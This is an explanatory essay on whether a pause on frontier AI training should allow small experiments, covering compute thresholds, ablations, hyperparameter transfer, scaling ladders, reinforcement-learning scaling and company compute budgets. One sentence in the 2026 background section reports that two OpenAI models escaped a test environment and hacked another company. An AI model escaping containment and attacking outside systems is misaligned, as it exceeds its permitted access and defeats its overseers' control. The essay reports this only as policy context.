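# Should a Pause on Frontier AI Training Permit Small-Scale Research and Experiments?

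## What a training pause forbids, and what it leaves open

A pause on frontier AI training is a rule, or an agreement between companies or states, under which developers of the most capable AI systems temporarily stop training more powerful ones. It usually forbids any training run that uses more than a threshold amount of computation, and allows smaller runs. But much of the work that makes a large run succeed happens in experiments thousands of times smaller, so a developer could comply with the pause and still use it to prepare for the next large run. People who favour a pause disagree about whether it should allow this.

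### Training runs and how to count them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a program combines with an input to produce an output. A training run is one continuous process that sets or changes a model's weights. The program feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

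Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Post-training then turns this predictor into something people can use. Developers train it further on worked examples and apply reinforcement learning, which Fortune (2026) describes as learning by trial and error to maximise some reward. For instance, a model learning to code attempts a programming task many times, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed the tests.

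The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. One operation, such as an addition or multiplication, is a FLOP (short for "floating-point operation"). FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations that hardware performs each second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

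For pre-training, a rule of thumb gives the total from two numbers:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

By the rule, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If we make the fair assumption that an Nvidia H100 chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in training, 20,000 of them would need about 52 days. A research experiment with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or three and a half days on a single chip. The large run uses 300,000 times as much compute as the small one.

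The rule fits reinforcement learning poorly because much of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts rather than changing its weights. Anyone drafting a threshold has to decide whether to count that computation.

### Why computation became the measure

Regulators would like to forbid dangerous models, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) rejected tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger for a pause, because such tests miss failures that nobody has thought to look for. They preferred a limit on computation, which lets a regulator step in before the capabilities appear.

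Pistillo and colleagues give a fuller case for basing a threshold on training computation. Every model needs computation to train, and performance generally tracks the amount used, though with occasional surprises. Developers can estimate that amount before a run, and outsiders can verify it afterwards. Since a frontier run costs millions of dollars, a threshold can apply to a few companies without affecting small firms, universities or individual researchers.

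The threshold spares small work by design, but this creates a problem because frontier developers do a great deal of small work and the threshold applies to each run separately. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling. Under that limit, a developer could carry out about 83,000 one-billion-parameter experiments, all of them permitted, before their combined computation equalled that of a single run at the limit.

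A fixed threshold also goes out of date quickly. As methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability, so a run below the threshold can produce what once required a run above it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel adjust the threshold when a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before. Pistillo and colleagues go further and treat the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as a measure of danger. Both proposals deal with the threshold itself, but the better methods come at least partly from small experiments, which are permitted wherever the threshold is set.

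### Three things called a pause

So far, "pause" has meant a halt to training runs above a threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues use the word this way when they describe a "Compute Pause Button", a system of controls on chips and their users that would temporarily stop training beyond a set amount of computation. Small experiments could continue under such a pause without anyone having to argue for an exemption, because they fall below the threshold.

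A broader pause would also halt capability research at every scale. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, includes a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps for internal use. One blunt way to enforce the ban would be to require companies to use all their computation for inference (running finished models) for outside customers, and to leave idle whatever they can't use that way. This would stop small experiments as well as large ones, including safety experiments. The AI Futures Project would like to make room for safety experiments, but expects difficulty in distinguishing safety research from capability research. It also concedes that, under the ban, companies might build up training data for later use and their staff would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing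 models.

An older scheme falls between these two. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities should pause "certain research and development activities". Whether small experiments could continue depends on which activities are included.

People also use "pause" more loosely, for measures that slow AI progress by limiting the computation companies may spend on it. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies give at least 70% of their computation to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else, including capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes having independent auditors verify how each company divides its computation, then shifting computation away from capability research. In the paper's illustration, the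 share spent on capability research falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", the runaway progress they fear once AI systems improve AI.

Under such a cap, small experiments are allowed, but they draw on the same allowance as large training runs, so a company that wants more of one must accept less of the other. An auditor doesn't need to know how big an experiment was, but does need to determine whether it was capability research, which a company has every reason to describe as something else. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the research they do under the safety share. A company that passed off capability work as safety research would then pay for the work alone and have to share the results with its competitors.

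Delaying the release of finished models doesn't restrict experiments of any size. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes such delays from limits on computation, on the ground that they don't slow the growth of capabilities.

Much of the argument in 2026 used "pace" instead of "pause", and the difference is partly one of degree. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the safety researcher Daniel Eth, who says pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not bolting a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause would probably be a blunder, because the country that halts may have to resume from a worse position. He finds pacing more attractive but adds that no one knows what it means in practice. This vagueness matters for small experiments,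 because a government could "pace" AI by capping final runs, rationing all research, or combining the two, and researchers would face quite different rules in each case.

### The months before a large run

A frontier run takes weeks or months and ties up a cluster that could be earning money, so developers try to settle as much as they can beforehand. The sequence below is schematic, and the sizes are rough illustrations chosen to fit the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run worked out above.

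1. **Idea.** A researcher proposes a change, perhaps a new mixture of training data or a different way of adjusting the weights. This takes no training at all.
2. **Small test.** The team trains a small model with the change and another without it, at around 10²⁰ FLOP each, and compares them.
3. **Sweep.** Dozens of runs of similar size, differing only in settings such as the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the weights), show which values work best.
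4. **Ladder.** A series of runs climbs from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. Researchers fit a curve through the results to predict how the large run will turn out.
5. **Medium-sized trial.** The team puts all the surviving changes together and trains at perhaps a tenth of full size, here 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to find what breaks.
6. **Final run.** The developer commits the whole cluster.

In this sequence, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls between the medium-sized trial and the final run. Everything before the final run is sub-threshold research. It is also preparatory research if its results would make a later large run better, cheaper or more certain to work.

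Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would cover the medium-sized trial, and lowering it to just under 10²² would cover the largest run on the ladder. Covering the small tests would require a threshold of about 10²⁰, an amount of computation one chip can do in a few days, and that would also cover a great many university projects. No threshold would restrict the idea itself, data collection, or the software that keeps thousands of chips working together.

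In real projects, developers move several ideas through the steps at once, drop most of them, and return to the small tests in response to results from a ladder. Post-training has its own sequence, in which developers try out tasks and rewards on short runs before starting a long one.

Anyone designing a pause therefore faces three questions. Should it forbid all, some or none of the earlier steps? Can a rule define those steps, when the same small run might serve the next frontier model, a test of a safety method or a student's thesis? And can anyone check compliance, when a forbidden run may occupy one chip for half a week? These questions are connected, because a good argument for banning preparation is of little use if inspectors can't recognise what is banned.

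### Why the questions became practical in 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026); one copy lists 1,171 signatories. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

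The letter asks for a working means of slowing or stopping AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it does not call for a stop or a pause. The letter still bears directly on small experiments, because its signatories worry that AI systems will take over AI research, and much of that research consists of running small experiments and reading the results. A threshold that caught only final training runs would not restrict most of this work.

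A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Soon after the letter, the AI Futures Project judged that the US government could already, with almost no preparation, make companies pace their work.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had voluntarily stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training to gather evidence about how its models behave and whether its safeguards work, so small experiments were part of its precautions. By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026),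 it had restarted the large run but was holding back some smaller experimental ones.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, choosing them by risk rather than size. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety before speed, from pacing across the field, which has to be "legible and verifiable". OpenAI could decide for itself what counted as smaller-scale training, and revise that definition two weeks later. Rivals bound by a common pause would need a definition they all accepted and a way to check whether the others were complying.

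## How small experiments prepare a large training run

Developers use small experiments to settle questions about a large training run that they would otherwise have to guess at. Some experiments compare two versions of a small model on one chip over a weekend, while others use thousands of chips for an hour and produce no usable model. A shared definition of small-scale training would have to cover both kinds of work.

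### Testing one change at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a model or training recipe to measure what that part contributes. Developers usually measure this by the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. After enough ablations, the developer knows roughly how much each part contributes and can leave the useless ones out of the large run.

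Most research on architecture (how the parts of a model fit together) and on optimizers (the rules that turn measured errors into adjustments of the weights) works this way, and the experiments can be tiny. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computation behind 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly published models. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all its experiments, including the ablations. One H100 could repeat them in little more than a day. The experiments for AdamW, a standard optimizer, used about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and those for RMSNorm, a method that takes little computation to keep the numbers inside a model within a workable range, used about 1.4 × 10²⁰. These totals understate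 the whole effort because Barnett could count only published experiments, which leave out failed attempts and most of the later checks at larger scale.

Data-mixture tests apply the same method to the training text. A developer has to decide what share of it should be web pages, code, mathematics and so on. The team trains the same small model on several mixtures and compares the results on text that none of the models has seen. For Llama 3, Meta trained several small models on each candidate mixture, used them to predict how a large model would do, and then tried the best candidate on a larger model. Testing on a larger model is sensible because good text is limited. A small run can draw a third of its tokens from an excellent but scarce source without repeating any of it, whereas a large run with the same proportions might have to repeat that source many times.

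### Finding settings that carry over

Developers use hyperparameter sweeps to find good values for settings such as the learning rate and the batch size (how many examples the program processes between adjustments). The result is a short list of numbers that someone can type into the large run's configuration.

A sweep takes less compute than the number of runs suggests, since researchers stop the poor ones early. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make this judgment. They collected 682 real training runs, showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run along with its settings and code, and asked it to predict the rest of the curve. In a pilot study on pre-training sweeps, they continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol forecast to finish best. Its final loss was within 1% of the sweep's range from the best, and this approach took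 34% to 43% less training than the simpler method of continuing whichever runs were ahead. Showing the forecaster related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%, so a developer's old logs reduce the compute needed for new experiments. But none of the methods reliably predicted which runs would fail.

The larger difficulty is that the best settings for a small model are often wrong for a big one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explained why and proposed a remedy. The problem comes from a model's width, the number of values that each layer passes to the next. Their toy example has two rows of *n* weights, U and V, where *n* is the width. The model multiplies its input by the sum

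V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ

Before training, the weights are random, with as many negative as positive. Under the usual conventions for a network of width n, each U is about 1 in size and each V about 1/√n. Most of the products of U and V cancel, so their sum is about 1 at any width.

After one step of training, each new V contains a small multiple of the old U, because the adjustment to V depends on U. The sum therefore now includes a small multiple of U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ². Squares are never negative, so they don't cancel, and their total is about *n*. That total is 32 times as large at a width of 8,192 as at a width of 256, so a learning rate that suits the narrow model makes the wide model's output far too large.

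Lowering the learning rate for the whole model as it gets wider works badly in a Transformer, because only some parts become unstable with width. The word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens, change by about the same amount per step at any width. If the learning rate is low enough to keep the other parts stable, the embeddings hardly learn.

Yang and colleagues instead scale each layer separately, which they call the maximal update parametrization. In the toy example, V starts at about 1/n instead of 1/√n and learns *n* times more slowly, while U learns *n* times faster. This divides the troublesome term by *n*, which keeps it at about 1. A single master learning rate multiplies all the others, and its best value barely changes as the model gets wider. A developer can set up the large model this way, tune only a narrow copy, and use the copy's settings for the large model.

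For their largest test, Yang and colleagues took a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They shrank the width to 256, leaving about 40 million parameters, and searched for settings at random on this small model. The search used 7% of the computation needed to pre-train the large one. With the settings copied from the small model, the large model beat OpenAI's published results for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and roughly matched those for the 13-billion-parameter version.

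Some of the gain may have come from other differences between the two models, however. The team retrained GPT-3 with its original settings as a baseline, but mistakenly gave it a different attention mechanism from the new model's. They also switched the new model, but not the baseline, to higher-precision arithmetic after its training kept failing. Smaller tests isolate the effect of the settings better. On a translation task, settings copied from a quarter-width model matched or beat those found by tuning the full model on the same computation budget, and training failed outright when the team copied settings without the rescaling.

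The method doesn't work for settings that stop a model from memorising its data, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. It is also less dependable when the large model has more layers instead of wider ones. Still, developers kept using the idea. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it described its own technique, MetaP, for choosing settings that carry over to larger models and longer training.

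The small model can stay the same size while the target model grows, which is the important property for a pause. A developer planning a run a hundred times larger than its last one could do much of the tuning on the same 40-million-parameter model, using one chip per run. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP would not affect this work.

### Predicting the large run from a ladder

Good settings don't tell a developer whether the large run is worth its cost. For this it runs a scaling ladder and fits this curve to the results:

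L(C) = E + A × C⁻ᵃ

Here C is the computation used and L(C) is the loss the model reaches with it. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation would remove. A sets how far above E the curve starts, and the exponent *a* sets how fast it falls. The developer estimates E, A and *a* from the small runs, then puts in the large run's value of C to predict its loss.

Suppose a team trains four models and gets the following results. The numbers are invented, and chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

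| Computation (FLOP) | Loss | Improvement on the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.75 | |
| 10²⁰ | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 10²¹ | 2.30 | 0.20 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 0.16 |

Each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by 0.8 times as much as the one before. If this continues, the next three increases will reduce it by 0.128, 0.102 and 0.082, or 0.31 in total, from 2.14 at 10²² FLOP to 1.83 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If computation kept growing without limit, the total reduction after 10²² FLOP would approach 0.64, so the floor E is 2.14 − 0.64 = 1.50. The exponent *a* is about 0.097, because 10 to the power −0.097 is 0.8, and A is about 87.

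The four runs together use 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.1% of the compute for the run they are used to predict. A thousand H100s could complete all four in eight hours.

A forecast from such a small ladder is fragile. Suppose the team had measured a loss of 2.15 on the ladder's largest run instead of 2.14, which a different random starting point could easily cause. Fitting the curve to the top three runs would then give 1.89 for the large run instead of 1.83. That difference of 0.06 is three-quarters of the 0.08 improvement that the original curve predicts from increasing computation from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers guard against such errors with more runs at each size and a medium-sized trial near the top. A low threshold would therefore still permit the smaller runs but prohibit the ones that do most to make the forecast trustworthy.

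The best-known examples are now a few years old. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final loss by fitting a curve of this form to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a series of runs from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, with several model sizes at each level of computation, to find the best balance between parameters and training tokens. Meta extrapolated the results to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gave an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, and built a model with 405 billion.

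Ladders are also the standard way to catch changes that help small models but not large ones. A team that compares two recipes at a single size learns only which is better at that size. If it runs a ladder for each, it can see whether the curves are converging or about to cross, and can drop a recipe that is ahead at 10²⁰ FLOP but likely to fall behind by 10²⁵.

Loss is only an indirect guide to what a model will be able to do, so a developer can predict its next model's loss to within a few hundredths and still be surprised by the model's abilities. Researchers have also used series of small models of increasing size to predict scores on particular tasks, as Zhao and colleagues note, but this adds a second estimate to the prediction of loss.

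### Rehearsing reinforcement learning

For years reinforcement learning had no equivalent of the ladder, so developers tried out recipes and scaled up whichever seemed to work. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to make the results of scaling up predictable in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study at Meta and several universities that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour).

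They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at a set of held-out mathematics problems that the model gets right. A pass rate can't go above 1, so instead of the curve for pre-training they fitted an S-shaped one:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited computation (not the same A as in the ladder). C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If B is 2, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

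The formula separates how high a recipe's performance can go from how quickly it gets there. A short test mixes these up, because with a small budget the faster recipe looks better even when its ceiling is lower. Khatri and colleagues found this with batch size. Small batches did better early on, but larger ones overtook them as the amount of computation grew.

The study went in stages, much as a developer would prepare a real run. The team first tested individual choices on a model with 8 billion parameters, at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each. One of the most valuable was calculating the model's last layer at higher precision, which raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran leave-one-out ablations, returning one component at a time to its original form and training for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these changes hardly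 affected the ceiling and mainly affected speed. The higher precision now made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but it helped again when the team tried the recipe on a larger one, so a developer who relied on the small ablation alone might have dropped it.

Finally, the team ran ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest.

This extrapolates much less far than a pre-training ladder does. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a run from its first half, using the same model throughout, and left predicting larger models' results from smaller ones to future work. Their good fit also applies to stable recipes, and they designed theirs to be stable. Zhao and colleagues found forecasting much harder on a broader collection of public reinforcement-learning runs. On a scale where 0 means doing no better than repeating the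 last value and 1 is a perfect forecast, the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13 on rewards, compared with 0.62 on the smooth loss curves of pre-training and fine-tuning. The best language model scored 0.43. On the published evidence, then, a developer limited to small experiments during a pause would end it knowing less about its next reinforcement-learning run than about its next pre-training run.

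But a threshold might not confine a developer to small experiments in reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, or 3.75% of the computation used for pre-training. Even if the chips had run at their theoretical top speed throughout, the total would be less than 4 × 10²³ FLOP, under a twentieth of a 10²⁵ threshold. If a rule counted reinforcement learning separately from the pre-training before it, a developer could carry out a full-scale reinforcement-learning run, as well as the small experiments that prepare for it, on a model it already had. Frontier runs have grown since then. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning computation increased more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

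### Practising with many chips

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so engineers split it and its training data across thousands. The chips then spend part of their time waiting for one another. Engineers have to reduce this waiting, fit the model into memory and recover when a chip fails. This work uses few FLOP, but it can take a lot of hardware.

Barnett gives the example of ZeRO, a 2020 method for splitting among chips the data that each would otherwise store in full. He rates the computation used to develop it as negligible, but the hardware was equivalent to about 50 H100s, while the Transformer's inventors had used the equivalent of less than a tenth of one H100. Nine of the 36 improvements in his list needed a negligible number of FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Engineers can check such a method by running a few training steps, confirming that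 the numbers match those from the old method, and measuring the time. They don't have to train a whole model, since the result would be the same.

The savings from efficient software can be as large as those from a better architecture. The earlier estimate of 52 days on 20,000 chips is based on each chip reaching about 40% of its top speed. If poor software limited them to 30%, the run would take 70 days.

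Even an hour-long, full-speed rehearsal on all 20,000 chips uses about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of a 10²⁵ FLOP limit. To restrict such work, a rule would have to limit how many chips a developer may connect for one job, even briefly.

### How developers divide their computation

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on experiments. The best estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI with new ones for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. A final run here is one that produced a released model.

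| Company | Period | Spending on computation for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figure rests on press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, when spending for the year's last quarter was still a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training computation and $1 billion for research computation, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the spread was two years, which makes $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. It estimated the cost of each model's final run separately. For GPT-4.5, by far the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days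 at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. So 9.6% is much too precise, but even the highest cost for GPT-4.5 is less than a quarter of the total.

The totals for the Chinese companies are more reliable because they come from company filings, but the costs of the final runs are again estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, about which little information is available. Without those models, the share falls to about 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%.

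The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during research, while people fix bugs or wait for results, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. For instance, if final runs took 10% of the spending and kept the chips twice as busy as other work did, they would account for 18% of the FLOP.

Not everything outside the final runs is a small experiment, either. Denain and Wu also count synthetic data generation and models that a company trained but never released. Some of those models, and some of the trial runs before a release, may have been large enough to exceed a threshold. The estimates classify runs by whether they led to a product, but a pause would classify them by size, and no company has published figures by size. A 10²⁵ FLOP limit on OpenAI in 2024 would probably have left most of its research budget unaffected,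 but the exact share is unknown.

Later figures show research spending rising, but not how companies divide it. Epoch AI reported a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computation for research and development in 2025. It therefore thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more total computation than developing GPT-4.5, although it estimates that GPT-5's final run was smaller. OpenAI would have appeared to be slowing down if judged by the size of the final run, which is the measure a threshold uses.

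Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computation and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its stock-market listing filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its model Claude. Anthropic runs all of this on one shared pool of chips and doesn't disclose how it decides how much each kind of work gets.

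## How much progress small experiments can make on their own

Developers spend heavily on experiments because they plan to follow them with large training runs. A pause would stop those runs, perhaps for years. Small experiments would then be useful to a developer only if they improved the models it could still train or produced methods that would help once the pause ended. The history of the methods used in today's models offers evidence on both possibilities.

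### What past improvements cost to find

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He wanted to know how much a limit on computation would have slowed the search for better methods. He chose 36 methods that developers had used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models these built on, regardless of how often other researchers cited the methods. For each one, he added up the FLOP used for the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware where he could find it.

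Counting the entries in his list gives the following picture.

| Cap on all the experiments behind one method (FLOP) | Methods within the cap, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 14 |
| 10²¹ | 18 |
| 10²² | 24 |
| 10²³ | 29 |
| 10²⁴ | 36 |

The nine methods that needed almost no computation fall within every cap. Barnett's example is a cap of a little over 10²¹ FLOP, the computation used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. That cap would have excluded only about half the methods.

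He got a similar result for a cap on hardware. If nobody could have used more than eight H100s' worth of chips, about half the methods would still have been possible, though he could determine the hardware used for only 23 of the methods. AdamW and the Transformer fit easily under both caps, but the two caps don't always exclude the same methods. A 2021 scheme for splitting a model across chips used almost no FLOP but needed the equivalent of about 480 H100s, so only a hardware cap would have stopped it.

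Both caps are far stricter than a pause. They limit the total compute used to develop a method, whereas a pause limits each run separately. Of the methods in the list, multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, used the most compute. Its experiments used 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP in total, less than 4% of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A pause at that threshold would have allowed the published experiments behind all 36 methods.

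New methods are taking more computation to develop, however. Excluding the nine methods that used the least, Barnett found that the FLOP used per method grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 3.4. The amount of hardware used grew by a factor of 2.1 a year. Computation per dollar grows by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers must also have been spending more money. If both trends continue to 2028, the median method will need 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. Even then, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP per run would permit the median method.

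The trend also reflects how much computation researchers used when it was plentiful, which may be much more than they needed. One of the newest entries, a 2024 technique that DeepSeek uses to spread work evenly among the parts of a model, took 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in ten days. Under a cap, researchers would run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

The catalogue's main weakness is hindsight, because every method in it went on to work in a large model, and a researcher looking at the original small experiments couldn't have known that it would. Barnett also had to leave out closed models, whose developers run the largest experiments, and post-training, where much recent progress has happened. Developers also favour their own inventions. DeepSeek came up with five of the 17 methods he lists for DeepSeek-V3.

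Each method also counts as one, whether it saved 1% of the computation or 90%. Barnett concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That is well supported if it means that researchers would keep finding new methods. We can infer less from it about how much those methods would help someone who could train only small models.

### Improvements that depend on scale

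Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that reaching a given capability takes less computation. Researchers often express the gain as a multiple, so a new method that needs 10 FLOP where the old one needed 30 is a 3× gain. A single multiple doesn't fully describe scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit differs between small and large runs.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000×. It found little sign in the historical data that new methods had changed how steeply performance improves with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to try to identify the sources of that 22,000× gain.

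They first ran ablations on a small Transformer, replacing its optimizer, normalization, way of encoding word order and other parts with older versions. Most of the newer parts gave a gain of less than 2×. The gains overlapped, so all the changes together, including the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, gave 7.9× rather than the 21.7× expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous estimates from other studies for better data and other things they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100×.

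The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to between 20 and 30 million parameters, and compared their scaling curves. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves gives a gap of about 77× at the scale of 2017's models. For an early Transformer without later refinements, the extrapolated gap is 352× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023. But the refinements made to Transformers after 2017 gave about the same benefit at every size tested.

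Gundlach and colleagues calculated that one other change depended on scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training data. The rule put too much into the model, partly because the researchers had derived it from runs that were too small. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study corrected it in 2022, which produced a gain of 3.7× at 2023 scale.

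The two scale-dependent changes produced gains of 352× and 3.7×, and everything else produced 2.6×, for a total of roughly 3,360× over the decade. Because gains multiply, their shares are best compared using logarithms, which attribute 88% of the total to the two scale-dependent changes. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of research may have produced a gain of only 20×, less than the improvement in chips.

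These figures rest on a long extrapolation. Training a 29-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, about a hundred-thousandth of the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues report their main result. When they varied the difference in steepness between the two curves by 25% either way, the scale-dependent changes kept their majority share. But they concede that researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and almost no time learning to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

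Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on computation could slow algorithmic progress substantially, by making the best methods harder to discover as well as less useful. Barnett's figures are a reason to consider those two effects separately. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain on the logarithmic measure, and its inventors found it with 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It already outperformed the alternatives at that size, and even at the tiny sizes in the MIT experiments. Researchers limited to small runs could therefore have discovered it and seen that it was better, but they could not have obtained most of the benefit and might not have guessed how large it was. The Chinchilla correction is a better example of a discovery hindered by reliance on small experiments. Barnett estimates that it took 10²³ FLOP, although that total is spread over hundreds of runs, all of them below a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

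*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the idea to its extreme in a pair of formulas. If A is the quality of the available methods and T is training computation, the usual assumption is that capability is A × T, so better methods always help. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

in which methods help only up to the level that computation can exploit. Suppose A and T are both 100, which gives a capability of 10,000. A pause then holds T at 100 while researchers raise A to 1,000. Capability stays at 10,000, and the research seems to have achieved nothing. When the pause ends and T rises to 1,000, capability jumps to 1,000,000. Without the research it would have reached 100,000.

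Real methods presumably lie between the two formulas. The paper also points out that cause and effect may run the other way, with researchers producing methods that favour large scale because they expected computation to keep growing. A pause would remove that expectation. A company that could train nothing above 10²⁵ FLOP would look for methods that work best at that scale, so the past decade would be a poor guide to how many it would find.

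There is some direct evidence that useful methods of this kind exist. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) sorts well-known methods into "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which work best at large scale. It then tests several on nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, at two sizes. The compute-independent methods together gave gains of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one, so a researcher who tested them only at the smaller size would have rejected them.

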